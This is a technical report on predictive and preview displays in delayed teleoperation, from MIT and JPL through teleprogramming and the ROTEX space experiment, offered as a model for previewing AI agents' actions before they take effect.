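# Predictive displays from delayed teleoperation as a model for previewing AI agents' actions

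## Background: acting through a delay, and agents that act through software

In teleoperation, a person controls a distant robot or vehicle through a communication link. The operator moves a joystick or control arm, the machine follows, and a camera sends back a picture of the result. Over a long or slow link, the picture arrives late. From the 1980s, researchers therefore gave operators a simulated robot on the screen that shows the effect of a command before the real picture can. People who supervise AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task by choosing and issuing actions in software, face a related problem. Engineers have addressed it with similar tools, such as a mode in which a program lists the changes it would make without making them. This report uses "preview" for any display of an action's expected effect before that effect is real or visible.

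Teleoperation developed in nuclear laboratories. According to Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Goertz built the first modern teleoperation machines at Argonne National Laboratory around 1945. These mechanical linkages let a worker outside a sealed "hot cell" handle radioactive material inside it. Motors and closed-circuit television later let the operator work from any distance. Delay hardly mattered when the operator was just outside the cell, but it became a major concern once engineers began to plan work on the Moon. In *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, Black (1970) puts the round-trip delay between the Earth and the Moon, by way of a relay satellite, at five to six seconds.

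### Move-and-wait

People normally steer by correction. They see how far the hand is from its target, close some of the distance and check again, many times a second. Suppose a robot's gripper is five centimetres short of a block and the operator's video runs three seconds late. The operator pushes forward five centimetres, sees no change and pushes again. Three seconds later the operator sees the gripper pass the block and pulls back, again too far. Control engineers call this instability. Each correction responds to an error that no longer exists, and so creates a new one. Sheridan notes that the robot's contact forces also make the system unstable if they reach the operator's hand late.

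McCandlish (1967), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, recalls that engineers once suspected a transmission delay would make remote manipulation impossible. Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tested this in experiments published in 1963. Their subjects had to grasp a small block under delays of 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds, using a deliberately crude manipulator that could move in two directions and close its jaws. Ferrell's "Remote Manipulation with Transmission Delay" followed in 1965. People could do the work, even when it required considerable accuracy. They typically made a small move without feedback, stopped, and waited out the delay to see the result before moving again. This strategy, called move-and-wait, works because the robot stands still during the wait, so the picture is up to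 date by the time the operator makes the next move.

Operators kept to the habit so consistently that Ferrell could predict how long a task would take. In symbols:

T = T₀ + N × (d + r)

Here T₀ is the time the task takes without delay, N is the number of waits, d is the round-trip delay and r is the operator's reaction time, which Sheridan and Ferrell set at 0.2 seconds. If a job needs 20 seconds without delay and 8 waits, and the round-trip delay is 3 seconds, each wait adds 3.2 seconds. The eight waits add 25.6 seconds, so the job takes 45.6 seconds. *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation* (Farajiparvar, Ying and Pandya, 2020) gives a version of the formula with one more delay at the end, presumably for the operator's last look at the finished grasp. With that version, the same job takes 48.6 seconds.

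Ferrell found that N, the number of waits, rises linearly with the task's index of difficulty, which he defined as the logarithm of the ratio of the distance to be covered to the tolerance at the end of the move. With logarithms to base 2, moving a block 32 centimetres to within 1 centimetre scores 5. The same move to within a quarter of a centimetre scores 7, so it takes more waits.

The formula leaves two ways to save time, which are to shorten the delay or to wait fewer times. In the example, halving the delay cuts the job to 33.6 seconds, and halving the number of waits cuts it to 32.8. A radio signal to the Moon can't be sped up, so for distant robots reducing the number of waits is more promising. Sheridan gives this as the reason for drawing a predicted arm over the delayed picture, because an operator who is surer of a move stops less often to check it.

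Ferrell's manipulator was so simple that his result might not have applied to a proper robot arm. Black, whose thesis Sheridan supervised, repeated the work with an arm that had six degrees of freedom and followed the operator's own arm and hand. He delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds by running videotape from one recorder to another about two feet away. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and lowered a plate over a peg, each at a large and a small scale, with and without the delay, for 360 trials in all. Nobody told them how to handle the delay, and all three alternated between moving and waiting. Each wait added slightly more time than the delay, consistent with the reaction-time term, and average completion time rose almost linearly with the average number of waits.

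With the delay, the tasks took about ten times as long, a far larger increase than in the worked example. The tasks were short but required a lot of fine alignment, so subjects had to wait many times to complete a few seconds of actual work. Black calls the round factor of ten a coincidence, since a different delay would have given a different factor. The final positioning of the object took a larger share of the time than it had without delay. Without delay, subjects had made up for the television's poor sense of depth by jiggling the gripper around the target until it looked right, but this technique was useless with a 3.5-second delay. The late picture also hid mistakes. A subject who pressed the jaws too hard against the table could no longer move the arm sideways, and might spend several moves and waits before finding out why.

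Black's evidence is limited because he counted the waits from tapes of the delayed trials. If people move and wait, more waits almost necessarily mean more time. He did not test Ferrell's stronger claim, that the number of waits can be predicted from how the task goes without delay. His completion times varied more with the delay than without it, probably because the number of waits differed from trial to trial.

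### Delays of less than a second

Shorter delays also impair performance, though people may respond to them by slowing down instead of stopping. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten participants use a joystick to drive a simulated mobile robot along a route as quickly and accurately as they could. Software delayed the commands by 0 to 500 milliseconds, in steps of 100. As the delay grew, the participants drove more slowly and strayed further from the path. The first statistically significant drops in speed and accuracy from one step to the next both came between 200 and 300 milliseconds. The participants' brain activity changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, which Chen and colleagues take as the range in which people begin to perceive the delay.

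A study of ten people with an average age of 23, all using one simulator, cannot establish a threshold for teleoperation in general. A sample this small is also likely to miss modest effects, so delays below 200 milliseconds may still be harmful even though the study found no significant change there. The 400-millisecond ceiling that Chen and colleagues suggest for system design calls for the same caution, because it rests largely on their failure to find a difference in speed or brain activity between 400 and 500 milliseconds.

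For surgical robots, *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*, a study with 34 subjects, reports a significant difference in task time between no delay and a delay of only 70 milliseconds. The delay at which operators adopt move-and-wait also varies. According to *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability*, many participants were already doing so at 200 and 300 milliseconds, whereas the subjects of *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* began to pause between moves only beyond 1.5 seconds. Differences in task and equipment probably explain much of this variation. The general relationship between delay and performance seems more consistent. *Models of the effect of teleoperation transmission delay on robot movement time* (2019) reports that movement time rises linearly with delay, whether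 the delay falls before or after the control action.

### Handing over the steps

An operator can also deal with the delay by giving up direct control. In 1967 Ferrell and Sheridan proposed supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and monitors while a machine carries out the steps. The operator sends one instruction, such as to grasp a block and lift it, and a computer beside the robot makes the small corrections with its own sensors. The operator then waits out the delay once per instruction instead of once per move. Sheridan adds that the arrangement helps even without a delay, where a robot must react faster than a distant person could, and that the subordinate machine need not be remote. Early results were mixed. McCandlish built a simulated manipulator at MIT whose operators could call up automatic routines for picking up a block, finding the hole it belonged in and setting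 it down. The routines reduced the strain of watching more than they shortened the work, and they took more training than direct control. McCandlish also had anecdotal evidence that operators wanted a picture while the routines ran, to stay confident that the machine was doing what they had intended.

### An agent's loop

The person who supervises an AI agent has much the same wish, although the agent is a program and may be running on the computer in front of them. A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer connects it to a second program that can run commands, edit files or send requests to other services. The two then work in a loop. The second program gives the model the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes a tool call, which is a request for one action in a fixed format. The second program carries out the action and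 adds the result, such as a list of files or an error message, to the record. The model reads the updated record and writes the next tool call, and the loop continues until the model writes a closing report instead.

Suppose a company's server is running out of disk space, and an administrator asks an agent to delete log files more than 90 days old. The agent's first tool call returns a list of 212 files, and its second deletes them. A successful deletion commonly returns nothing, or a code meaning "no error". A third call shows that the disk now has room, and the agent reports that the job is done. The exchange may take less than a minute. But suppose one of the files was a record that an accounting program reads once a quarter. None of the three results would show this. The administrator finds out when the accounts fail to run, and can recover the file only if somebody kept a backup.

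Transmission delay plays no part in this, since each result can come back almost at once, but the agent's view of the server is still limited to what its tool calls have returned. Each result describes the server as it was at the time of that call. The administrator may see even less if they read only the closing report.

The administrator could insist on approving every tool call. That would bring back something like move-and-wait, with the delay coming from a person's review instead of the signal's travel time. If a job needs 40 calls and each approval takes 15 seconds, the approvals alone take ten minutes, and someone has to be there for each one. Even then, the administrator can judge only what is on the screen. A deletion command may show only a folder name and an age limit, which wouldn't be enough to tell that it was about to delete an accounting record.

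Engineers propose previews for both kinds of work because in both a person has to judge an action before seeing its effect. The robot operator's picture arrives late, so a simulated arm gives them something to steer by while they wait. The agent's supervisor may see the effect promptly, but only after the action is done. If the administrator had seen the 212 file names before the deletion ran, they might have recognised the one that mattered.

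## A simulated robot drawn over the delayed picture: MIT and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory

In 1984 Mark Noyes, a student at MIT, and his adviser Thomas Sheridan presented a display that helps the operator steer during the delay by overlaying a line drawing of the robot arm on the late video. The drawing moves as soon as the operator does, so it shows where the arm will be once it has carried out the commands already on their way.

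### How the drawn arm works

*Review of Teleoperator Research* (Sheridan, 1984) describes the mechanism. The operator's control signal travels over the link to the distant arm and, at the same time, to a computer beside the operator, which holds a model of the arm and moves it immediately. The computer works out where the modelled arm would appear to the distant camera and draws it there over the latest video frame. Each frame is a single snapshot, so all parts of it are equally old.

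Suppose the signal takes 1.5 seconds each way and the operator moves the arm at 2 centimetres per second. The drawn arm starts at once, the real arm after 1.5 seconds, and the arm in the video after 3 seconds. From then on the drawing leads the video by 6 centimetres, which is the speed multiplied by the round-trip delay. If the operator stops after 5 seconds, the drawn arm has moved 10 centimetres, the real arm 7 and the arm in the video 4. The real arm finishes 1.5 seconds later, and after another 1.5 seconds the video shows it in the same place as the drawing.

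The operator can therefore steer by the drawing almost as if there were no delay. They move the drawn gripper to the block, stop, and begin the next move without waiting to see the last one on the video. In the earlier example, with 20 seconds of work and eight waits of 3.2 seconds, a drawing that eliminated six of the waits would cut the total from 45.6 seconds to 26.4.

The operator can also check the model by pausing for one round trip. If the drawing and the video still don't line up, the computer may have the camera's position slightly off, or the real arm may have stopped against an obstacle. Each check takes a full round trip, though, so an operator who checks after every move is back to move-and-wait.

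The drawing predicts only the arm. In the example, the video shows the block where it was 1.5 seconds ago, and a command sent now will reach the arm 1.5 seconds from now, so the operator is relying on the block to stay put for 3 seconds. If it drifts at 1 centimetre per second, the gripper will close 3 centimetres from where it should. Sheridan suggests that the operator could mark a moving object on several successive frames so the computer can predict its path too. When he wrote, researchers had demonstrated the drawing for an arm, but not for an arm mounted on a vehicle that the operator was also controlling.

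### How much time it saves

Sheridan reports that, with delays of 1 to 3 seconds, the display reduced completion times for a variety of manipulation tasks "by 50-150 percent reliably". This can't be literally true, because a 100 percent reduction would bring the time to zero. He may have meant that the tasks took 50 to 150 percent longer without the display, which would be a reduction of 33 to 60 percent. Or he may have divided the time saved by the time the tasks take with no delay. His abstract doesn't give raw times, name the tasks or state the number of subjects.

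*The Effects of Predictive Displays on Performance in Driving Tasks*, by Matheson, Donmez and colleagues, cites Noyes and Sheridan for a different figure, a time improvement of over 70 percent on simple manipulation tasks. This figure is also ambiguous. If completion time fell by 70 percent, the saving is outside the range of 33 to 60 percent. If operators worked 70 percent faster, completion time fell by 41 percent, which is within that range. The original timings are probably in Noyes's master's thesis, *Superposition of graphics on low bit rate video* (1984).

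Any of these savings is plausible. A drawn arm can remove waiting, but it probably can't make a job quicker than it would be with no delay. In the worked example, that limits the saving to 25.6 seconds out of 45.6, or 56 percent. The subjects in Black's 1970 thesis took about ten times as long with the delay, so removing every wait would have saved them about 90 percent of that time. The possible saving depends heavily on the task, so a percentage isn't very informative unless the task is given. The saving at MIT was probably large, but neither figure is clear enough to use as a measurement.

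Matheson and colleagues' own experiment is easier to interpret. Driving under a delay of several seconds is difficult and highly stressful, they write, citing Sheridan's 1993 review, *Space teleoperation through time delay*. They had 12 engineering and computer science students drive a real rover through an obstacle course, seeing the course only through the rover's camera. In three of the four conditions, the video ran 3 seconds late, roughly the delay for a rover on the Moon. One of these gave the drivers no help. In another, the computer drew a green outline on the late picture to mark the rover's present position and white outlines to mark where it had just been. In the third, the computer cropped and stretched the late picture to approximate the view from the rover's present position. The fourth condition used live video.

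Both displays made the students significantly faster. Each closed at least half of the gap between the median times with late and live video, and the students also rated the work as less demanding. But neither display helped them keep clear of the obstacles. They passed closer to the middle of each gate with live video than with any of the late pictures, which did not differ significantly from one another. Perhaps the students used the extra confidence to drive faster instead of more carefully, since they were told to drive fast without hitting anything. With 12 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

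The rover displays assume that the ground is flat and level and that the rover does exactly what the operator commands. Matheson and colleagues regard the first assumption as the main limitation, because the Moon isn't flat. They point out that errors can't build up for longer than the delay, because the computer starts each prediction from the newest frame. The errors can still be sizeable at high speed, since a rover travelling at 20 kilometres per hour, the top speed they consider, covers about 17 metres in 3 seconds.

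### The phantom robot

By 1990 computers could draw more lifelike images than stick figures. *The phantom robot* (Bejczy, Kim and Venema, 1990) describes a display built at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre in Pasadena, California. The "phantom" was a detailed moving model of a PUMA, a common industrial robot arm, drawn over the camera's view of the real one. JPL was preparing for robots in low Earth orbit. Such a robot is close, but Kim, Schenker and Bejczy expected a round-trip delay of 2 to 8 seconds (*Graphics Simulation and Training Aids for Advanced Teleoperation*) because the signals would pass through several relay satellites and ground stations.

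For the phantom to line up with the real arm, the computer has to know how the camera turns positions in the room into positions on the screen. The JPL team found this by calibration. The operator used a mouse to click on a point of the graphics model, such as a corner of the forearm, and then on the same point in the camera picture. After several such pairs, the computer solved for the camera's calibration matrix M, a table of 12 numbers. In symbols:

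[u v w] = [X Y Z 1] × M

X, Y and Z give a point's position in the room, and the point appears on the screen at u/w across and v/w up. Dividing by w makes distant things look smaller. Each matched pair gives two equations, one for each direction on the screen, so six pairs give twelve. With more than six pairs, the computer computes the matrix that best fits them all.

The simplest way of solving these equations can give a slightly distorted answer, because the nine numbers in the matrix that represent the camera's rotation may not describe a pure rotation. Kim and colleagues therefore also offered a slower method that replaces those nine numbers with three angles, for pan, tilt and swing. The operator could choose either method.

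The operator could also choose between a solid phantom and a wire frame. Bejczy, Kim and Venema (1992) write in *Predictive Display For Teleoperation With Delay* that the realistic graphics improve control by giving cues of depth, perspective and lighting. However, a solid phantom hides part of the video, possibly including the real arm, while a wire frame lets the operator see both arms.

The JPL team tested the phantom on a very simple tapping task with one arm and one camera view. The phantom significantly improved performance while the arm was moving freely under a long delay. Bejczy and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. Kim and colleagues report the same result but don't give the size of the improvement.

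Both papers add that general three-dimensional work appears to need either two views or a stereoscopic display. A single camera projects every point along a line of sight onto the same spot on the screen, so the phantom's gripper may seem to touch a block when it is 10 centimetres in front of it, however accurate the calibration matrix is. A second camera to the side would show the gap. With live video, an operator can jiggle the gripper to feel for the block, but they can't do this with a phantom, which passes straight through drawn or filmed objects.

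### Rehearsing a command before sending it

In a predictive display, the real arm will repeat whatever the phantom does. Suppose the operator drives the phantom into a panel and pulls back at once. The command to pull back follows the bad command along the link, so the real gripper also hits the panel and stays against it for as long as the operator took to react. A predictive display gives the operator only about the same chance to avoid mistakes as they would have with no delay.

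Kim and colleagues distinguish this from a preview display, in which the operator moves the simulated arm without sending commands to the real one. Sheridan had drawn the same distinction a few years earlier. He imagined an operator in the middle of a mission rehearsing a manoeuvre on a simulator until satisfied, and only then committing the real machine. The simulator could follow the real machine's movements between rehearsals, so that each one would start from the real machine's current position.

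JPL designed its preview display around the repair of the Solar Maximum satellite. Two astronauts had repaired the real satellite in 1984 during a seven-hour spacewalk, and the hardest part was replacing an electronics box. JPL planned to repeat that part by teleoperation on a partial mock-up, using two robot arms with eight joints each. The operator would first pick a segment of the task from a menu, such as cutting the tape on a thermal blanket, and then choose one of four options in preview mode:

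- **Teleop.** The operator rehearses the segment by hand on the simulated arms.
- **Auto.** The operator watches a motion that planners prepared in advance.
- **Record.** The computer saves the operator's commands during a rehearsal.
- **Playback.** The computer runs the saved rehearsal again on the simulated arms.

After the preview, the operator could do the segment by hand on the real robot, send the prepared motion, or send the recorded rehearsal.

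JPL's planning simulations show what such a rehearsal can catch. With the panel over the electronics box open at 100 degrees, the simulated screwdriver couldn't reach some of the screws near the hinge at the right angle. At 115 degrees it could reach them all. In another run, a poor choice of angle for one joint in each arm made the two elbows collide as the right arm moved away from the satellite, and the software coloured the colliding parts red. Both faults resulted from sizes and positions that the team had measured, so the team could find them in a model before any real hardware moved.

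A rehearsal can't allow for things that the model leaves out, and if the satellite shifts before playback, the robot repeats a motion that was right for the old position. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest sending prepared motions only where the arm moves through free space, away from obstacles. For work that involves contact, they prefer manual control because the calibration of the cameras and surroundings isn't accurate enough. They also want the operator to be able to stop the robot at any time, but the delay makes a stop command arrive late. With a 3-second round trip, an arm moving at 2 centimetres per second travels 6 centimetres after the first sign of trouble before a stop command can reach it, even if the operator reacts instantly.

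### Contact

Kim and colleagues recommend the predictive display for free motion in surroundings that barely change. In free motion, the arm's position depends almost entirely on its commands, so the computer can predict it from those commands and an accurate model of the arm. Once the gripper touches something, the arm's position also depends on where the object is, how hard it is and whether it slides.

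An error that is harmless in free space can then do damage. Suppose the drawn gripper stops at the surface of a panel, but the real panel is 5 millimetres closer than the model assumes. The real arm's target is then 5 millimetres inside the panel. If the hand resists displacement with 10 newtons of force per millimetre, it presses on the panel with 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5-kilogram object. The drawing still shows the gripper just touching the panel.

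JPL's answer was compliance control, which makes the hand give way like a spring when something pushes against it. With a softer hand that resists at 1 newton per millimetre, the same 5-millimetre error produces only 5 newtons. Kim and colleagues treat the two techniques as complementary, with the predictive display for the approach and compliance control for contact and insertion.

The operator may also want to feel the contact, but force feedback that arrives late makes the system unstable. Sheridan suggests returning only unexpected or large forces, and only briefly, while the system reduces or cuts off the operator's own commands. Another approach is to predict the force from a model at the operator's end, where there is no delay. Sheridan's group took this approach in *Control of telemanipulators with time delay* (Buzan, 1989), an MIT doctoral thesis that developed a predictive aid with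 force feedback. *A model-based predictive operator aid for telemanipulators with time delay* (Buzan and Sheridan, 1989) presented the work at a conference.

Predicting a force requires much more knowledge than predicting a position. In JPL's training simulator, for example, an operator feels computed forces while putting a peg into a hole. Outside the hole, the peg may be touching nothing, pressing against the wall or catching on the entrance. Inside, it may be free, touching with its side, touching with its tip or wedged at two points. Each case produces different forces, and a small movement can change one into another. To simplify the calculation, Kim and colleagues assumed a perfectly rigid hole and no friction, and used a rough approximation for the moment of entry. Even so, the picture slowed from as many as 60 frames per second to as few as 16 during contact. That was acceptable for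 training, where the peg and hole existed only in the computer. For a real task, the operator would also need to know that the modelled hole was in the right place, because feeling forces computed from a wrong model could be worse than feeling none.

### A preview cut from a recorded scan

In remote ultrasound, a picture of the robot isn't much use by itself, because the person doing the scan looks almost entirely at the ultrasound image, which arrives late. *Visual-Haptic Model Mediated Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound* (Black, Tirindelli and colleagues, 2025) cites a trial of a commercial system in which delay in the ultrasound video made it impossible to find the desired view in 24 percent of cases.

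Their system predicts both the force and the image. A depth camera measures the surface of the patient's body, and the operator's control handle pushes back as soon as it meets the modelled surface. The robot also sweeps the ultrasound probe over the area beforehand to record a three-dimensional scan. When the operator moves the handle, the computer works out where the probe would be and immediately shows a slice of the scan at that position and angle. The real image appears on another screen when it arrives. The operator uses the slice to get close to the right view, then the real image for final adjustments.

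Fifteen volunteers tested a prototype on a training block containing a branching artificial blood vessel. They had to find particular views of the vessel and follow its two branches, keeping each one centred. Each volunteer did this once without delay and twice at each of two delays, once with the preview image and once without it. All five scans used the predicted force. Black and colleagues report delays of 500 and 1,000 milliseconds, but these are one-way, so the round-trip delays were about 1 and 2 seconds.

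| Round-trip delay | Preview image | Mean total time (seconds) | Mean effort rating (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 189 | 4.3 |
| 1 second | No | 220 | 6.1 |
| 1 second | Yes | 163 | 4.3 |
| 2 seconds | No | 192 | 7.4 |
| 2 seconds | Yes | 159 | 5.3 |

At both delays, the volunteers were significantly faster with the preview image and found that the task took less effort. They saved most of the time while finding the right views, which at the shorter delay took 69 seconds on average with the preview and 128 without it. Following the vessel took about as long either way, but the volunteers kept it better centred and pressed more evenly with the preview.

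Black and colleagues conclude that the preview compensated completely for the 1-second round trip, because time and effort didn't differ significantly from the scan without delay. The effort ratings support this reasonably well, but the times are harder to interpret. Without the preview, a 2-second delay added only 3 seconds to the average scan, so there was little slowdown to compensate for. Individual times also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 148 seconds in the scans without delay. The volunteers had no preview in those scans, so the preview may simply be useful at any delay, including none.

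The training block was also unusually easy to predict because it was fixed to a board. The team scanned it once, before the tests. A patient breathes, shifts and has gas in the bowel, and the pressure of the probe changes the shape of the tissue beneath it. Black and colleagues plan to keep the recorded scan current by adding new images as they arrive, and they expect the preview to become less useful in proportion to its error. They leave the question of how much movement the system can tolerate to future work.

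### Generating the missing video

A remote driver can't rely on a recorded scan of the road, because other cars and pedestrians keep moving. Instead, a video model, a program trained on large amounts of footage, could generate the frames that haven't arrived yet. In *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) tested five publicly available video models on this task without further training.

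The footage came from the driving simulator CARLA and ran at 15 frames per second. Each model had to generate the next eight frames of each clip, or about half a second of driving. Three of the models received the previous nine frames, and the other two received only the last one. In a working display, the computer would measure the current delay and show the generated frame that corresponds to the present. Khalil and Kwon scored each generated frame by the average difference between its colour values, which run from 0 to 255, and those of the true frame. They ran every model at two picture sizes.

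| Model | Error, 256 × 160 pixels | Error, 512 × 320 pixels | Seconds to generate one frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTX 2B | 14.2 | 11.6 | 3.1–3.2 |
| LTX 13B | 22.3 | 19.6 | 3.7–3.9 |
| Wan I2V 1.3B | 26.9 | 23.5 | 2.7–2.9 |
| Wan VACE 1.3B | 89.4 | 32.1 | 2.5–3.8 |
| SVD 1.1 | 78.7 | 83.2 | 1.3–1.5 |

All five models were far too slow for video at 15 frames per second, which allows about 0.067 seconds per frame. They took roughly 20 to 60 times as long. The most accurate, LTX 2B, needed about 25 seconds to generate half a second of video, and the larger version of LTX was slower and less accurate. SVD was the fastest, but its frames soon broke up into unrealistic fragments. At the smaller picture size, SVD's error fell over the eight frames, which Khalil and Kwon suspect happened because the model was drifting towards a vague, generic scene.

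The speeds come from a single graphics card with standard software, and Khalil and Kwon expect that optimisation and further training would help. The accuracy figures are harder to judge because the benchmark doesn't include a simple alternative, such as repeating the last frame that arrived. Much of the picture may hardly change over half a second of slow town driving, so even frames with an error of 11.6 might be no more accurate than the delayed video. No one tried to drive with the generated frames.

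Noyes and Sheridan's computer moved the drawn arm in response to the operator's commands, but Khalil and Kwon gave the video models past frames without any steering or braking commands. If a driver turned the wheel during the delay, a model used this way would continue the picture along the old path until video of the turn arrived.

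## Simulated commands corrected by the robot's own sensors: teleprogramming and the ROTEX space experiment

With the displays at MIT and JPL, the real arm repeated whatever the simulated arm did, so an error in the model became an error in the real movement. Researchers in Pennsylvania and Germany reduced this problem by sending instructions that the robot could adjust with its own sensors as it carried them out. At about the same time, a group at the University of Michigan also loosened the link between the simulated and real arms, but by changing the timing.

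### Letting the simulated arm run ahead

The simulated arm that Noyes and Sheridan drew on the screen moves at the real arm's pace, so a slow robot delays an operator who already knows what to do next. Conway, Volz and Walker (1990), in *Teleautonomous systems*, let the two arms move separately. As the operator steers the simulated arm, the computer sends a list of positions to a memory beside the real arm, and the real arm moves through them in order. The operator manages the list with three controls, designed as foot pedals.

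The first is the time clutch. While it is engaged, the simulated arm can move only as fast as the real one. When the operator disengages it, the simulated arm moves as fast as the operator can steer. The computer records the order of the positions but not their timing, and the real arm follows the path as fast as its motors allow. A line on the screen, which the Michigan team called a smoke trail, marks the path the real arm has yet to follow.

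Disengaging the position clutch stops the recording. The operator can then try an approach to a small object with the simulated arm, overshoot and try again, while the real arm works through its earlier commands. The simulation serves as a preview display in the middle of a job. When the operator re-engages the clutch, the computer adds the simulated arm's current position to the list, and the real arm goes straight there from the last recorded position. The real arm doesn't repeat the failed attempts, but the operator hasn't rehearsed the movement it will make. If the operator steered around a post during the trial, the direct route may run through the post.

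The time brake deletes commands that the robot hasn't yet carried out, starting with the most recent, and the simulated arm runs backwards along its trail. It is meant for when the operator sees something move into the planned path. Like the stop command at JPL, the brake signal arrives late. The brake also starts at the far end of the path, so it has to work back to the obstacle before the arm gets there. An emergency version deletes all the remaining commands and stops the arm, but its signal takes just as long to arrive. Conway and colleagues also describe how a second operator can take over by bringing their own simulated arm to the end of the trail and continuing from there.

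In the Michigan team's first trials, three people used a robot arm to touch five switches in turn, with delays of 0, 2 and 4 seconds. The whole system was in one room, so the team created the delays in software. The team plotted one subject's results, which show that the simulated arm reduced both the time the person took to specify the movements and the time the robot took to make them. Disengaging the time clutch reduced the person's time further. People easily outpaced the robot when its joints could turn at no more than 0.5 radians per second, but it kept up when the limit was 1 radian per second. This fits the claim in *Tele-autonomous systems*, a conference paper on the same controls, that they improve performance even without a delay.

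The switches stayed still, so the trials couldn't show what happens when the model is wrong. The model's errors should grow as the operator works further ahead. In the earlier example, a block drifting at 1 centimetre per second moved 3 centimetres during a 3-second round trip. If the operator's commands also wait 20 seconds in the list, the block will have moved 23 centimetres by the time the gripper arrives.

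### Turning contact into instructions

Paul, Funda and colleagues (1991), in *Model Based Teleoperation To Eliminate Feedback Delay*, proposed sending the robot a short program instead of a list of positions, a method they called teleprogramming. At the University of Pennsylvania, they built a simulation in which the operator controlled an on-screen arm by moving a small real one. When the on-screen arm touched a modelled surface, the small arm's motors pushed back, so the operator could feel along the inside of an on-screen box with their eyes closed.

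A computer detects these contacts and translates them into instructions. If the operator brings the arm down onto the floor of the box and slides it into a corner, the robot receives a program along these lines:

1. Move to the point where the simulated arm touched the floor, while monitoring the force at right angles to it.
2. When that force appears, follow the surface and press as hard as the operator pressed.
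3. Slide towards the corner, while monitoring the force in that direction.

In the earlier example, a stiff arm pressed with 50 newtons on a panel that was 5 millimetres closer than modelled. Under these instructions, the arm stops moving forward when its sensor detects the real panel, then presses only as hard as the operator did. It uses the coordinates only to estimate where contact will happen.

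The robot also needs a tolerance so that its arm stops if it meets nothing. With a tolerance of 20 millimetres, for example, the arm could absorb the 5-millimetre error, but it would stop and report a fault if the panel had come off altogether. In *Teleprogramming*, a dissertation proposal about the robot's side of the system, the computer generates commands using preset criteria for the types of motion to expect. The proposal covers delays of about 1 to 20 seconds.

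The programs have no "if this happens, do that" branches. Paul and colleagues argue that a programmer can't foresee everything that might go wrong, and that each correction could also go wrong. In their design, the robot reports the error and leaves the correction to the operator. The display flashes and returns to the point where the robot got stuck, and the small arm in the operator's hand takes on the constraints the real robot has met. The operator then tries something else. In January 1991 the team hadn't started on this part. By February 1993 the project's third report, *Model Based Teleoperation to Eliminate Feedback Delay NSF Grant BCS89-01352* (1993), described a robot that sends back data after an error so that the operator can experience how it actually moved.

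If this works, the delay slows the operator once per error instead of once per move. In a job of 30 instructions with a round-trip delay of 10 seconds, an operator who waits after every instruction spends at least 300 seconds waiting. In teleprogramming, the operator keeps going and loses roughly 10 seconds of simulated work per error, the amount done before the report arrives. Two errors lose about 20 seconds, plus the time needed to correct them. An operator who has worked further ahead loses more each time.

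The calculation assumes that the robot detects its errors. A force sensor can detect that the arm has touched something in about the right place, but it can't identify the object. If the arm touches a loose cable lying across the panel, the contact may still be within tolerance, and the robot will then go on to the next instruction without detecting the error.

In *Shared Control For Teleoperation With Time Delay*, Khurshid, Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah distinguish teleprogramming, which sends commands in batches, from a predictive display, which streams them continuously. The operator may release a batch once satisfied with the simulated plan, or the system may send one automatically, for example twice a second. Only an operator who controls the release can rehearse a plan before sending it, as with a preview display.

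### ROTEX

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) tried a closely related method in orbit. Its robot experiment, ROTEX, flew on the space shuttle Columbia in the spring of 1993, as part of the Spacelab D2 mission. *DLR's Advanced Telerobotic Concepts and Experiments for On-Orbit Servicing* describes it as the first remotely controlled robot in space. Either the astronauts on board or a team at Oberpfaffenhofen, near Munich, controlled a small arm with six joints inside an enclosed cell. The team on the ground had a round-trip delay of 5 to 7 seconds.

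The gripper had an unusual number of sensors for its size, including two force-torque sensors, nine laser range finders, touch sensors and a pair of tiny cameras. DLR's *ROTEX (1988–1993)* lists four ways of operating the arm. It could follow a program prepared on the ground, an astronaut could steer it while watching stereo television, or an operator on the ground could steer it using a predictive display. In the fourth, tele-sensor-programming, the operator demonstrated a task in a simulated world that included simulated sensor readings, and the robot later performed it using its real sensors.

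Suppose a simulated range finder reads 30 millimetres when the gripper is in the right place to close on a part. In orbit, the part has shifted 4 millimetres further away, so at the planned position the real range finder reads 34. The robot moves forward until the reading is 30 and closes the gripper. The shift would have spoiled a movement defined only by coordinates, but here the operator doesn't need to know about it.

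This division of work resembles supervisory control, and Reintsema and colleagues call it shared autonomy. DLR also ran the sensor feedback loops in the simulation on the ground. Without them, the simulation would have shown the arm going exactly where the operator sent it, while the real arm adjusted its own path.

But the simulated loops could respond only to the modelled part. In the example, the real gripper finishes 4 millimetres from the simulated one because the correction has worked. At MIT, a gap between the drawing and the settled video was a sign that something was wrong, but an operator using shared autonomy has to decide whether a gap is a fault or a successful correction.

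The robot completed all three of its main tasks. It assembled a small truss from identical parts, opened and closed a bayonet connector (which locks with a push and a twist) to imitate replacing a unit on a satellite, and caught an object floating freely in the cell. In *ROTEX*, Hirzinger (1994) attributes the success to the gripper's sensors, the feedback loops and the simulation on the ground. Khurshid and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that a predictive display let an operator on the ground work without move-and-wait. But the display and the sensors worked together, so the completed tasks don't show how much either contributed, or how large a model error the robot could have corrected.

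### Catching a floating object

The team made the object by cutting the corners off a metal cube with 2-centimetre edges, leaving eight triangular faces and six square ones. According to Dyna-Vision's *Vision-guided grasping in Space*, the triangles were bright metal and the squares were dark, which presumably made the edges easier for a computer to find.

The arm's on-board computers could handle force and range readings but not images because, as Reintsema and colleagues explain, no image-processing hardware had been proven for use in space. The cameras in the gripper therefore sent their pictures through several relay satellites and computer centres to Oberpfaffenhofen. Computers there estimated how the object was moving, worked out what the arm should do and sent the commands back by a similarly long route, so control based on vision was subject to the full delay.

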